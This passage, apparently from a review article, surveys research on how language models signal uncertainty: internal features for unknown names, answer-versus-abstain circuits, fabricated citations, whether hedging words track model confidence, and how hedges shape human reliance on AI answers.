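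Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The features that separated the two most clearly were in the middle layers and worked across all four categories. One unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", both slightly altered versions of familiar names.

To find out whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers changed the activations while the model was running:

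$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here *x* is the model's activations, *d* is the feature's direction, and α sets how strongly to add it. They tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player it had previously declined to discuss.

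The features came from the base model, although Gemma learned to refuse such questions in post-training. Post-training seems to have used a signal that the model already had. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added direction was about twice as large as the activations, so the experiment is better evidence that the features can change an answer than of how much they matter in ordinary use.

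The experiment counted refusals, so it does not establish that the unknown-name feature makes "may" more likely. It also left out names for which the model got only one fact right. Ortvik may belong to this group, since the model knows her first novel and perhaps little else. Her name could be familiar enough to prevent a refusal even though the model knows nothing about a second book.

### Why the doubt does not stop the answer

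Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that decide between answering and declining. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin a phrase such as "I don't know":

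$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

A Δ of zero or more means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for questions that could not be answered from the information available, so the models distinguished them from answerable ones. The average AUROC for separating the two using Δ was 0.81. But the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

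The researchers then gave each part of the model an adjustable gate and found which parts affected Δ most. In a typical model, these were about 5% of the parts they examined. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the tendency to answer. Strengthening the parts that favoured answering tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but strengthening those that favoured abstaining even a thousandfold had little effect on unsupported answers.

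A small classifier that read these parts directly made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than Δ. The improvement also appeared in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. The parts therefore contain some information about whether to answer that is lost when the model combines them.

This could explain how a model can register doubt and still give a title, but the evidence is indirect. The unanswerable questions had no definite answer or lacked a necessary passage, and were not about unknown names. The measure also has no category for tentative answers. It counts a reply that opens with "She may also have written" as an answer because "She" does not begin an abstention, so the study cannot show whether late signals that fail to stop an answer add a hedge to it instead.

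### Falling back to a vaguer statement

People who are unsure of a detail often say something less specific. For example, someone who doesn't know where a cyclist was born may say only that he is Australian. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) name this move after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they have grounds for. A speaker who can't do both can choose a vaguer statement that is still true.

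Srinivas and colleagues tested whether base models do the same. They took 4,492 facts covering eight relations, such as where a person was born or which company owns a product. For each fact, they wrote prompts with three amounts of context and ten vaguer endings. For the cyclist Allan Peiper, who was born in Victoria, Australia, the vaguer endings included "his hometown" and "a region in his country". They also replaced the real names with invented ones of a similar kind.

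The models came from the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so the researchers could check how often a sample of the names appeared in it. Depending on the relation, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name between zero and two times.

Probes distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. They worked best on layers just before the middle. A second set of probes, which read the activations immediately before the model completed the sentence, predicted whether the completion would be specific or vague. These performed at chance in the early layers but well in later ones.

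But the models did not combine these two kinds of information. When they completed sentences about invented people, they still mostly named a specific place. An unlucky first word might have committed a model to a specific answer, so the researchers also compared the probabilities the models gave to ready-made endings. The smaller models gave higher probability to true, vague endings, while the larger ones gave higher probability to false, specific ones. Longer context shifted probability further toward the specific endings.

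These results show what next-token training produces, since Pythia models have no post-training. Part of the preference may reflect how people write. Almost nobody writes that a cyclist "was born in a region in his country", so a model that has learned written English well should give that ending a low probability even if it has not learned where he was born. The invented names came from another language model, and the probes may partly have learned what that model's names look like. The study supports the claim that unfamiliarity does not automatically lead to vagueness more strongly than the claim that models can recognise every unknown name.

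### Training a model to choose the level of detail

Ellinger and Groh tried to teach a model to be only as specific as its knowledge allowed. They asked it for the birth and death dates and places of well-known people, drawing 20 answers to each question. They then trained it to give the most specific answer that at least 16 of the 20 supported, such as 1879 when nearly all the answers agreed on the year but not the day. If no answer had enough support at any level, they trained it to say "I don't know". For a second set of questions, on subjects such as authors and occupations, they trained it to answer at the most specific level at which it ranked the correct answer above 20 wrong ones.

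Their scoring rewards detail but penalises errors. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. A right answer about a date scores

$$G = \frac{\ln(1000/\Omega)}{\ln(1000 \times 365)}$$

where Ω is the length in years of the period the answer leaves open.

| Answer | Period left open | Score if right |
|---|---|---|
| Century | 100 years | 0.18 |
| Decade | 10 years | 0.36 |
| Year | 1 year | 0.54 |
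| Exact day | 1/365 of a year | 1.00 |

A model that is certain of the year scores 0.54 by giving only the year. If the model has a chance *p* of getting the exact date right, giving the date scores 2*p* − 1 on average, which is higher than 0.54 only when *p* is above about 77%.

Scores in the next table are multiplied by 100. For the "one fixed level" column, the researchers reduced all of the untrained model's more specific dates to a single level, which they chose after seeing which one scored best on the test.

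| Model | Dates: before | Dates: after training | Dates: one fixed level | Places: before | Places: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | −34.1 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 | −12.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 | −19.3 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

Many of the wrong dates had the right year, so reducing Ministral's dates to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%. At least for Ministral and Qwen, training did more than make every answer vaguer, since both clearly beat the best fixed level of specificity. On three other sets of questions, all four models also gave less specific answers more often when the untrained model had been unsure.

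Gemma, the largest model, benefited least. On types of question it had not been trained on, its accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, but the untrained version still did better in a comparison that ranks abstaining above a wrong answer. In 916 of the 1,103 cases where the untrained version did better, training had replaced an abstention with an error. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the 16-out-of-20 rule may have encouraged the model to answer when its samples disagreed, but they did not test other cut-offs.

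The method works better for birthdays than for invented books. Everyone has a birth date, so a vague enough answer is always true. The vaguer version of "her second novel was *The Tidewater Ledger*" is "she wrote a second novel", which is also false. In the earlier example with ten replies, six named some second novel, too few to pass an 80% threshold, so the model would have learned to say "I don't know". If nine had named one, the model would have learned to say she wrote a second novel, even though none exists.

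### Invented references

Of the things language models invent, references are the best measured because researchers can look each one up. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 recent computer science papers. Fifteen references were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

The prompt told the model to leave blank any field it was unsure of. One of the invented references gives four authors, a year, a title and a real journal, but no volume, issue or page numbers. If the blanks reflected doubt, it was about minor details and not the paper's existence, much as a sentence might express doubt only about a novel's year.

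Another of Niimi's examples shows how a model can assemble a false reference from real material. When asked for papers on a marketing technique, GPT-4.1 gave "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The paper does not exist, but some of the authors' names, the opening of the title and the journal's name all appear in real publications.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) measured how common such mixtures are. Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models, compared them with three databases, and scored each match from 0 to 100. About 42% scored below 80, the threshold for a confirmed match. Naser divided these unverified references into four groups.

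| Match score | Naser's description | Share of unverified references | Share of all references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probably real | 58.3% | 24.3% |
| 50–64 | Near miss: a corrupted version of a real title | 31% | 12.9% |
| 30–49 | Distant composite, loosely based on real work | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Below 30 | Pure invention | 6.0% | 2.5% |

Most references in the largest group are real. A second model with web search checked 75 of them and found 71 to be genuine. Excluding this group lowers the share of references that failed to match from 42% to about 17%.

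Naser concludes that models distort real references more often than they invent new ones. The scores only partly support this, because they don't clearly separate distorted references from invented ones. Matching the year of a real paper earns up to 20 points, and titles in the same field share many words, so an invented title could score above 50 even if the model didn't draw on any particular paper.

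Repetition was a useful sign that a reference was real. References that a model gave in only one of three attempts matched a real paper 29% of the time, compared with 89% for those it gave at least twice. Naser also asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. A request for a reference, like the words "may also have written", prompts the model to supply a title.

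In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without web search for the missing reference in each of 69 biomedical passages. Of 24,518 replies, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. These percentages are not comparable with Naser's because the tasks, models and matching rules differ.

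In 50 of the passages, the missing reference was itself a fabrication in a published paper. The request therefore assumed a source that may not have existed, much like a question about Ortvik's second novel. The titles the models gave had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the published fabrications, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models were mostly making up new references instead of repeating those.

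Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the author list was right only 52% of the time, though the journal and year were right more than 95% of the time. Models typically gave the correct first author and then invented the co-authors. Other references paired a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. For example, one listed a study of fat tissue and the heart with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

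Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests, saying that it could not supply reliable details, and fabricated a reference in 10.2%, the lowest rate of any model. When it answered, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and fabricated a reference in 13.0% of requests. Topaz and colleagues counted only outright refusals and did not record whether models expressed doubt about the references they supplied.

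Some invented references reach print. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). They found 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025, with at least one reference to a work they could not identify. The true number is probably higher because they looked closely only at references their software had flagged. They also caution that a false reference does not prove that a paper's authors used AI, since people can copy errors from search engines and reference managers.

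A few faulty references in published papers contain something like a hedge. Sakai and colleagues reproduce one marked "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024", which expresses doubt only about whether the paper will appear at that major machine learning conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, describes another that lists its author as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and ends with "URL or arXiv ID to be updated". That reference still gives the title and year without qualification.

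## Whether hedging words follow the model's confidence

A model may internally distinguish Ortvik's real novel from *The Tidewater Ledger* and still not use that distinction when choosing between a plain statement and one hedged with "may". *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wording follows intrinsic confidence in 16 models, using questions from ten datasets that covered general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense. The models answered first with no instruction about uncertainty and then with four different instructions to express it. The researchers scored the answers with cMFG, which averages faithfulness over levels of confidence.

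With no instruction, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The models often didn't hedge, and sounded almost completely sure even when their samples disagreed. With the best instruction for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. The phrasing of the instruction made little difference, and size helped only slightly. Qwen2.5 scored 0.59 with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.62 with 72 billion. A model that hedged every answer to sound 50% sure could score 0.75, so these averages don't show that the hedges followed confidence.

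Liu and colleagues also checked whether models sounded more decisive on the datasets where they were more confident. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation was indistinguishable from chance. The exceptions were the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.65, and an early version of Tülu 3 8B trained only to imitate good answers, at 0.40. Tülu's correlation was −0.08 after preference training and 0.14 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. This fits the sceptics' suspicion that preference training weakens the link, since reward models penalise hedges. But the other base model in the test, Qwen2.5 7B, had a correlation of only 0.14. These figures compare averages over whole datasets, which could hide a link between individual answers and their wording.

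All the faithfulness scores depend on a language model that judges how sure an answer sounds. Liu and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of common hedges, and the one they chose correlated with those ratings at 0.67. The judging method from the 2024 study by Yona and colleagues reached only 0.21 on the same test, so that study's low faithfulness scores may partly reflect a poor judge.

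### When correcting for accuracy makes hedges less faithful

Correcting a model's wording for past errors, as Yeh and colleagues do, can make the wording less faithful. If the model's samples agree 90% of the time but the correction lowers the expressed confidence to 60%, the wording is better calibrated but is 30 percentage points below the model's own confidence.

Liu and colleagues tested three calibration methods on four models and four datasets. With a basic instruction to express uncertainty and no calibration method, cMFG was between 0.51 and 0.62.

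- Temperature scaling fits a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. It raised cMFG in eight of the 16 comparisons and lowered it in five.
- Fact-and-Reflection prompts the model to state relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence. The scores fell to between 0.17 and 0.29.
- Shifting Attention to Relevance estimates uncertainty by giving more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. The scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.17.

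The last two drops look too large to come from hedges alone. If each answer makes one claim and the answers cover every level of confidence, even the least faithful wording would score 0.25. Lower scores suggest that the answers were clustered at a few levels of confidence, or that the methods changed something besides the hedges. Also, Shifting Attention to Relevance measures uncertainty and doesn't itself reword answers. The experiment is good evidence that better calibration doesn't guarantee faithful hedges, but weaker evidence that it harms faithfulness as much as these scores imply.

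### Telling a model that it knows its own mind

Liu and colleagues also tried 12 more elaborate prompts, such as worked examples, step-by-step instructions and a promised reward for faithful answers. The best raised a model's average by up to 0.08, but no prompt helped in every case. They then developed MetaFaith, a prompt-writing method that draws on metacognition, a person's awareness of their own thinking. A language model writes an instruction that follows one of three strategies, and the user places it before the conversation. One strategy is to ask the model to reflect on its confidence before answering. Another is to describe it as an agent that is very good at sensing its own uncertainty. The third adds examples of hedges to that description.

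The third strategy worked best overall. Across 14 models and ten datasets, it raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 over no instruction and up to 0.24 over the basic instruction, with little change in accuracy. The table gives results on PopQA for instructions that GPT-4o wrote. Instructions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote did about as well.

| Model | Basic instruction | Hedge examples only | Self-awareness only | Both |
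|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Giving the models examples of hedges, without mentioning self-awareness, produced about half of the gain for Gemini and most of it for the other three. No score in the table exceeds 0.75, which a model could get by expressing 50% confidence in every answer. Much of the improvement could therefore come from models hedging more often rather than from choosing better which answers to hedge. Human raters did prefer the new answers to those from the basic instruction in 83% of comparisons.

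### Letting each model define its own hedges

The scores so far assume that a model means by "possibly" what people mean by it. A model that used the word in its own way could score badly and still be perfectly consistent, and a reader who learned its habits could then decode it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this more lenient standard on 13 models and 11 datasets. It defines the marker internal confidence (MIC) of a hedge *E* as the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contain it:

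$$\text{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\text{containing}\,E} \text{conf}(s)$$

where *S* is the number of such sentences in the model's answers to one dataset. The models had instructions to hedge precisely and to use at most one hedge per sentence. The study treats the absence of a hedge as a marker too, so plain sentences also have an MIC.

The table gives some of the values for Qwen3-32B.

| Hedge | Obscure people and works (PopQA) | Difficult short facts (SimpleQA) | Spotting hallucinations (HaluEval) | Science exam questions (SciQ) |
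|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

This model is more confident when it uses "possibly" in answers about school science than when it uses "probably" in answers about an obscure author. Across all 11 datasets, its confidence when it uses "possibly" ranges from 0.24 to 0.89.

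To measure this instability, the researchers estimated each hedge's MIC on one set of questions and compared it with the model's confidence in new sentences containing the same hedge. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 when the new sentences came from the same dataset and 0.26 when they came from a different one. Every model had a larger error when the dataset changed.

Within a dataset, different hedges also went with similar levels of confidence. On PopQA, 16 points separated "probably" from "possibly" in Qwen3-32B's answers. Across the 13 models, the standard deviation of the MIC values within a dataset averaged between 8% and 29% of their mean. Confidence in individual sentences generally ran from 0 to 1, so a lack of variety in confidence doesn't explain the similarity.

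The order of the hedges looked much more stable across datasets when the ranking included plain, unhedged sentences. Without them, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5, and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash, though it rose slightly for two other models. Most of the apparent order therefore came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging.

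Some broad distinctions between hedging words still hold. In Qwen3-32B's published values, "probably" has a higher MIC than "possibly" on all 11 datasets, by between 3 and 43 points. Someone who asks this model about several obscure novelists can reasonably infer that it is more confident in the book titles it calls probable than in those it calls possible. They can't assign a percentage to either word without knowing how the model uses it on that subject, and they can't compare a "probably" about novels with one about chemistry. Because the MIC describes the model's consistency, a high value doesn't mean that the titles exist.

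Individual sentences can differ widely from these averages. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, although its confidence in that sentence was 1.00, compared with an average of 0.35 for "uncertain" on that dataset. Hedged sentences can also have higher average confidence than unhedged ones. On science questions, GPT-5's average confidence was 0.81 in sentences with "most likely" and 0.74 in those without a hedge.

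The study also tested a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models. The prompt made the hedges less distinct in all four, with the relative spread falling from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.17 to 0.12 for Qwen3-32B. This supports the suspicion that such prompts make a model sound more tentative without making it choose among hedges more carefully.

### The same phrases from people and models

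Petridis and colleagues found that models, when asked what probability words mean, rank them much as people do, but models don't necessarily use the words that way. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* collects the values people gave 115 phrases in earlier psychology studies, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. It then fits a second set of values to each model's answers, choosing the numbers that best predict which answers are right. For GPT-4o on science exam questions, the fitted value was 0.36 for "very likely" and 0 for "likely", compared with 0.85 and 0.66 for people.

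These fitted numbers describe accuracy on one dataset, not the model's confidence. Some are probably based on very few answers. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all received exactly 0.355, which would be unlikely if each had appeared in many answers.

With the human values, GPT-4o's hedges on grade-school mathematics had an AUROC of 0.41, so answers that sounded surer were wrong more often. Using the fitted values raised it to about 0.60. On science exam questions, the fitted values reached 0.70, slightly better than a measure that used the probability of the answer itself. Values fitted to one model also worked fairly well on others, with AUROCs of 0.60–0.72, so models seem to share some ways of hedging that differ from people's.

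A model that has a probability might still hedge badly because it can't find the right phrase for it. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested that step alone. They gave nine models sets of 100 predicted probabilities for an event, such as a flood or an allergic reaction, and asked them to choose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Their score measures how consistently stronger phrases went with higher probabilities, and penalises models that leave phrases unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 and always chose the same phrase for the same input. Its choices were on average 8 points from the midpoints that experts assign to the phrases, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points.

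The models did much worse when they had to describe how uncertain the prediction itself was, which depended on how tightly the 100 probabilities clustered. None scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. These scores exaggerate the mistake of keeping to a phrase such as "somewhat certain", because every set was quite tightly clustered, with a standard deviation of about 7 points at most. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers against the actual spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

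GPT-5.4 can evidently turn a given probability into a suitable phrase. This study did not test how well it hedges about its own answers, but if it does so poorly, a lack of vocabulary is unlikely to be the reason. The smaller models may both lack the vocabulary and hedge poorly about their own answers.

### Hedges compared with other signals

Tao and colleagues tested whether hedges indicate an answer's correctness as well as other measures do. They converted hedges into numbers with the small model they had trained on human ratings, then measured how well those numbers separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives AUROCs on SimpleQA.

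| Model | Hedges, ordinary prompt | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Stated number | Agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not tested |

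With an ordinary prompt, the hedges of half these models performed at or near chance. With one added instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's hedges performed better than any other signal in the table. Part of that improvement may come from refusals, which Tao and colleagues count as zero confidence, rather than from better hedges.

GPT-5's percentages separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but its hedges barely did, even when it was instructed to hedge. Claude Sonnet 4 showed nearly the opposite pattern, with informative hedges but percentages that did no better than chance. GPT-5's hedges improved substantially when it reasoned for about 1,000 tokens before answering.

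Since few users tell a chatbot to hedge, Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to hedge unprompted. They drew ten answers to each of 200 questions, sorted the questions into five levels by how much the answers varied in meaning, and trained the model on sentences that larger models had written for each level. The method resembles Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, except that the hedged sentences come from other models. On a different set of questions, NQ-Open, the AUROC of the hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73, level with the best of the other measures, and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, while the untrained model reached 0.66 when told to hedge.

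### An internal direction for hedging

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched models' activations for what controls tentative wording. They ranked questions by how unsure a model's answers sounded and selected the questions at each end of the ranking. At each layer, they averaged each group's activations at the last token of the question and took the difference between the two averages as a direction for tentative wording, much as Fein and colleagues found one for hedging in reward models.

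Adding multiples of this direction to the activations while the model wrote its answers made the answers sound less sure, and subtracting them made the answers sound surer. This worked in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and, more weakly, Qwen2.5 7B. A direction taken from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets, so it isn't specific to one subject.

The direction may have more to do with refusing to answer than with choosing between "may" and "probably". The measure of tentative wording gives high scores to both refusals and hedges, and Ji and colleagues note that without intervention the models rarely gave an answer that sounded unsure. The groups also differed before the model began its answer. The model may therefore set its tone based on the question, perhaps because the name in it is unfamiliar, before it has come up with a particular title to doubt.

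Ji and colleagues compared how uncertain a model sounds with its semantic entropy, a measure of how much its repeated answers differ in meaning. The average correlation over three datasets was 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.28 for Mistral and 0.32 for Qwen. It was 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that the two may be more closely related in larger models. The lowest figure, 0.05 for Llama 8B on PopQA, is partly an artefact of refusals. The model declined 43% of those questions, and repeated replies of "I don't know" sound very unsure but have a semantic entropy close to zero.

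They then tried to align the wording with semantic entropy. When entropy was high but the wording sounded sure, they added the direction in proportion to the gap. They never subtracted it, so the method could only make answers more tentative. The table shows the results averaged over the three datasets, as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Hedged errors after | Refusals | Right answers |
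|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Confident errors fell by about a fifth in the largest model and by more in the others, while accuracy fell by one or two points. In Llama 8B and Mistral, though, about two-thirds of the reduction came from errors that disappeared, mostly because the model refused to answer, and only a third came from errors that gained a hedge. A reply about *The Tidewater Ledger* would more often have become "I don't know" than a sentence with "may". The correlation between tone and semantic entropy rose from 0.34 to 0.55 in Llama 8B and from 0.28 to 0.60 in Mistral.

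A control experiment with Llama 8B suggests that only part of the reduction in confident errors can be credited to the direction itself. On TriviaQA, adding a random direction of the same strength cut confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, almost as much as the real direction, which cut them to 19.0%. The real direction did clearly better on the other two datasets. On NQ-Open, for example, it cut confident errors from 40.2% to 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for the random one.

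### Style or report

Without special instructions, models' hedges are of little use to readers. Most models seldom hedge, and in Tao and colleagues' results, several models' hedges hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. Some models give more useful hedges when instructed to hedge. Within one model's answers to one set of questions, hedges can predict errors about as well as repeated sampling does, though refusals may account for part of this.

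The other sceptical claim, that hedges are not reports about the model, is harder to test with this evidence because it only compares answers to different questions. A model that hedged more on obscure names would produce informative hedges, an internal direction that is active before the answer begins, and a higher MIC on easier subjects, all of which appear in the data. Those who think hedges can be reports can point to GPT-5, whose percentages contained information that its hedges lacked, and to the intervention by Ji and colleagues, which brought wording and uncertainty closer together without retraining the model. These results suggest that hedges could become reports, but don't establish that they already are.

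Comparing repeated answers to the same question would remove the effect of the subject. Researchers could ask a model for the title of Ortvik's second novel a hundred times and check whether "may" appears more often with titles it gives only once than with titles it gives repeatedly. If the model hedges only because the name is obscure, there should be no difference, since the name is the same every time.

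A second test would use two models with different gaps in their knowledge. Researchers would collect questions that model A answers consistently and model B does not, and an equal number where the reverse is true. If hedging reflects a model's own confidence, each model should hedge mainly on the questions where its own answers vary. If hedging depends on the question's subject, both models should hedge on the same questions.

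## How hedged errors affect trust and reliance

If a chatbot says that Ortvik "may also have written" *The Tidewater Ledger*, a book that does not exist, a reader can add the title to a reading list, ignore it or look it up. The hedge protects readers if it makes them doubt the invented book without also making them dismiss real books that the model hedges about.

Yona and colleagues expect suitable hedges to let readers treat doubtful claims as hypotheses, while Kalai and colleagues worry about readers who ignore the hedges. Others think readers misread hedges or tire of them, and would be better served by sources, which they can check themselves.

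### Trust, reliance and checking

The studies relevant to this dispute measure different things. Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is the choice to act on its answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) takes this distinction from research on human factors. Checking means looking for evidence that an answer is right, and scepticism means recognising that it may be wrong. Researchers often conflate reliance, checking and scepticism, according to a review by Simon Blanchard, Aaron Garvey and Laura O'Laughlin that is summarised in Legal 500's *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (2026). A librarian might distrust chatbots and still order *The Tidewater Ledger* because she is in a hurry, or trust them and still consult a catalogue first.

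Reliance is appropriate when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong. A hedge that only lowers trust will therefore help readers avoid some wrong answers but also lead them to reject some right ones.

### Plain answers sound confident

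Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game about little-known national capitals with an AI agent called Marvin. Players saw each question and only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, but only about 10% of the time when it hedged. They also relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, so they took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

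People probably react less strongly to a hedge in real use than they did in the game. Players had only the wording to go on because there was no answer to judge, and they could "look it up" by choosing an option on the screen, without doing a search.

Sadi and colleagues report that, across the five open models they tested, hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time. That works out to about 56 right and 44 wrong answers in every 100, with hedges on 6 of the right ones and 11 of the wrong ones. The next table compares this pattern with no hedges and with two other ways of placing 17 hedges, assuming that readers accept 90% of unhedged answers and 10% of hedged ones.

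| Hedges | Right answers accepted, of 56 | Wrong answers accepted, of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 |
| Placed at random (10 right, 7 wrong) | 42 | 34 |
| As the models placed them (6 right, 11 wrong) | 46 | 31 |
| Only on wrong answers | 50 | 26 |

With the models' own hedges, the reader avoids about nine errors but loses about five right answers. With randomly placed hedges, the reader loses more right answers than they avoid wrong ones. Even if 17 hedges were all placed on wrong answers, the reader would still be left with 26 errors, because most wrong answers would have no hedge.

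### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested the effect of placement on 210 people. In the puzzle task, a person describes a piece, and an AI model that can see 24 similar pieces picks one and places it. Participants read recorded exchanges from the person's side, without seeing the model's board, and judged whether the model had picked the right piece.

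With the model's original messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.50). The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the messages with wrong moves. Participants then accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones. They detected errors about as well as people who could see the board.

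This is the best evidence that hedges can protect people, but the researchers knew which moves were wrong and hedged only those. The description also accounts for some of the improvement. Even with these hedges, participants accepted more than a third of the wrong moves.

Another group of participants saw hedges where the model's stated beliefs about the pieces were most uncertain. This uncertainty separated right moves from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC about 0.55). Participants deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges this poorly placed can do more harm than good. Sadi and colleagues found that models' unprompted hedges discriminated almost equally well (0.56). The tasks differed, but the two figures suggest that ordinary hedges are closer to the harmful kind than to the helpful kind.

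Participants only stated what they would do, and their choices did not change the recorded exchange. In a live conversation, a hedge might also prompt a clearer description of the piece, an effect this experiment could not measure.

### The same hedge in different company

The effect of a hedge also depends on its grammar. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. The questions were medical, and people relied less on hedges with a personal pronoun than on hedges without one, according to Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I.*

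One possible reason is that "I'm not sure" expresses the speaker's own doubt, while an impersonal hedge can sound like a description of the evidence. For example, "Sources disagree about Ortvik's second novel" expresses doubt but also implies that sources discuss a second novel, so an impersonal hedge can add another false claim to the original error.

*REL-A.I.* reused the trivia game in three experiments, each with 50 new people. Players again saw only how each reply began, but each person now played with several agents, so the researchers could compare how the same person treated the same phrase from different agents.

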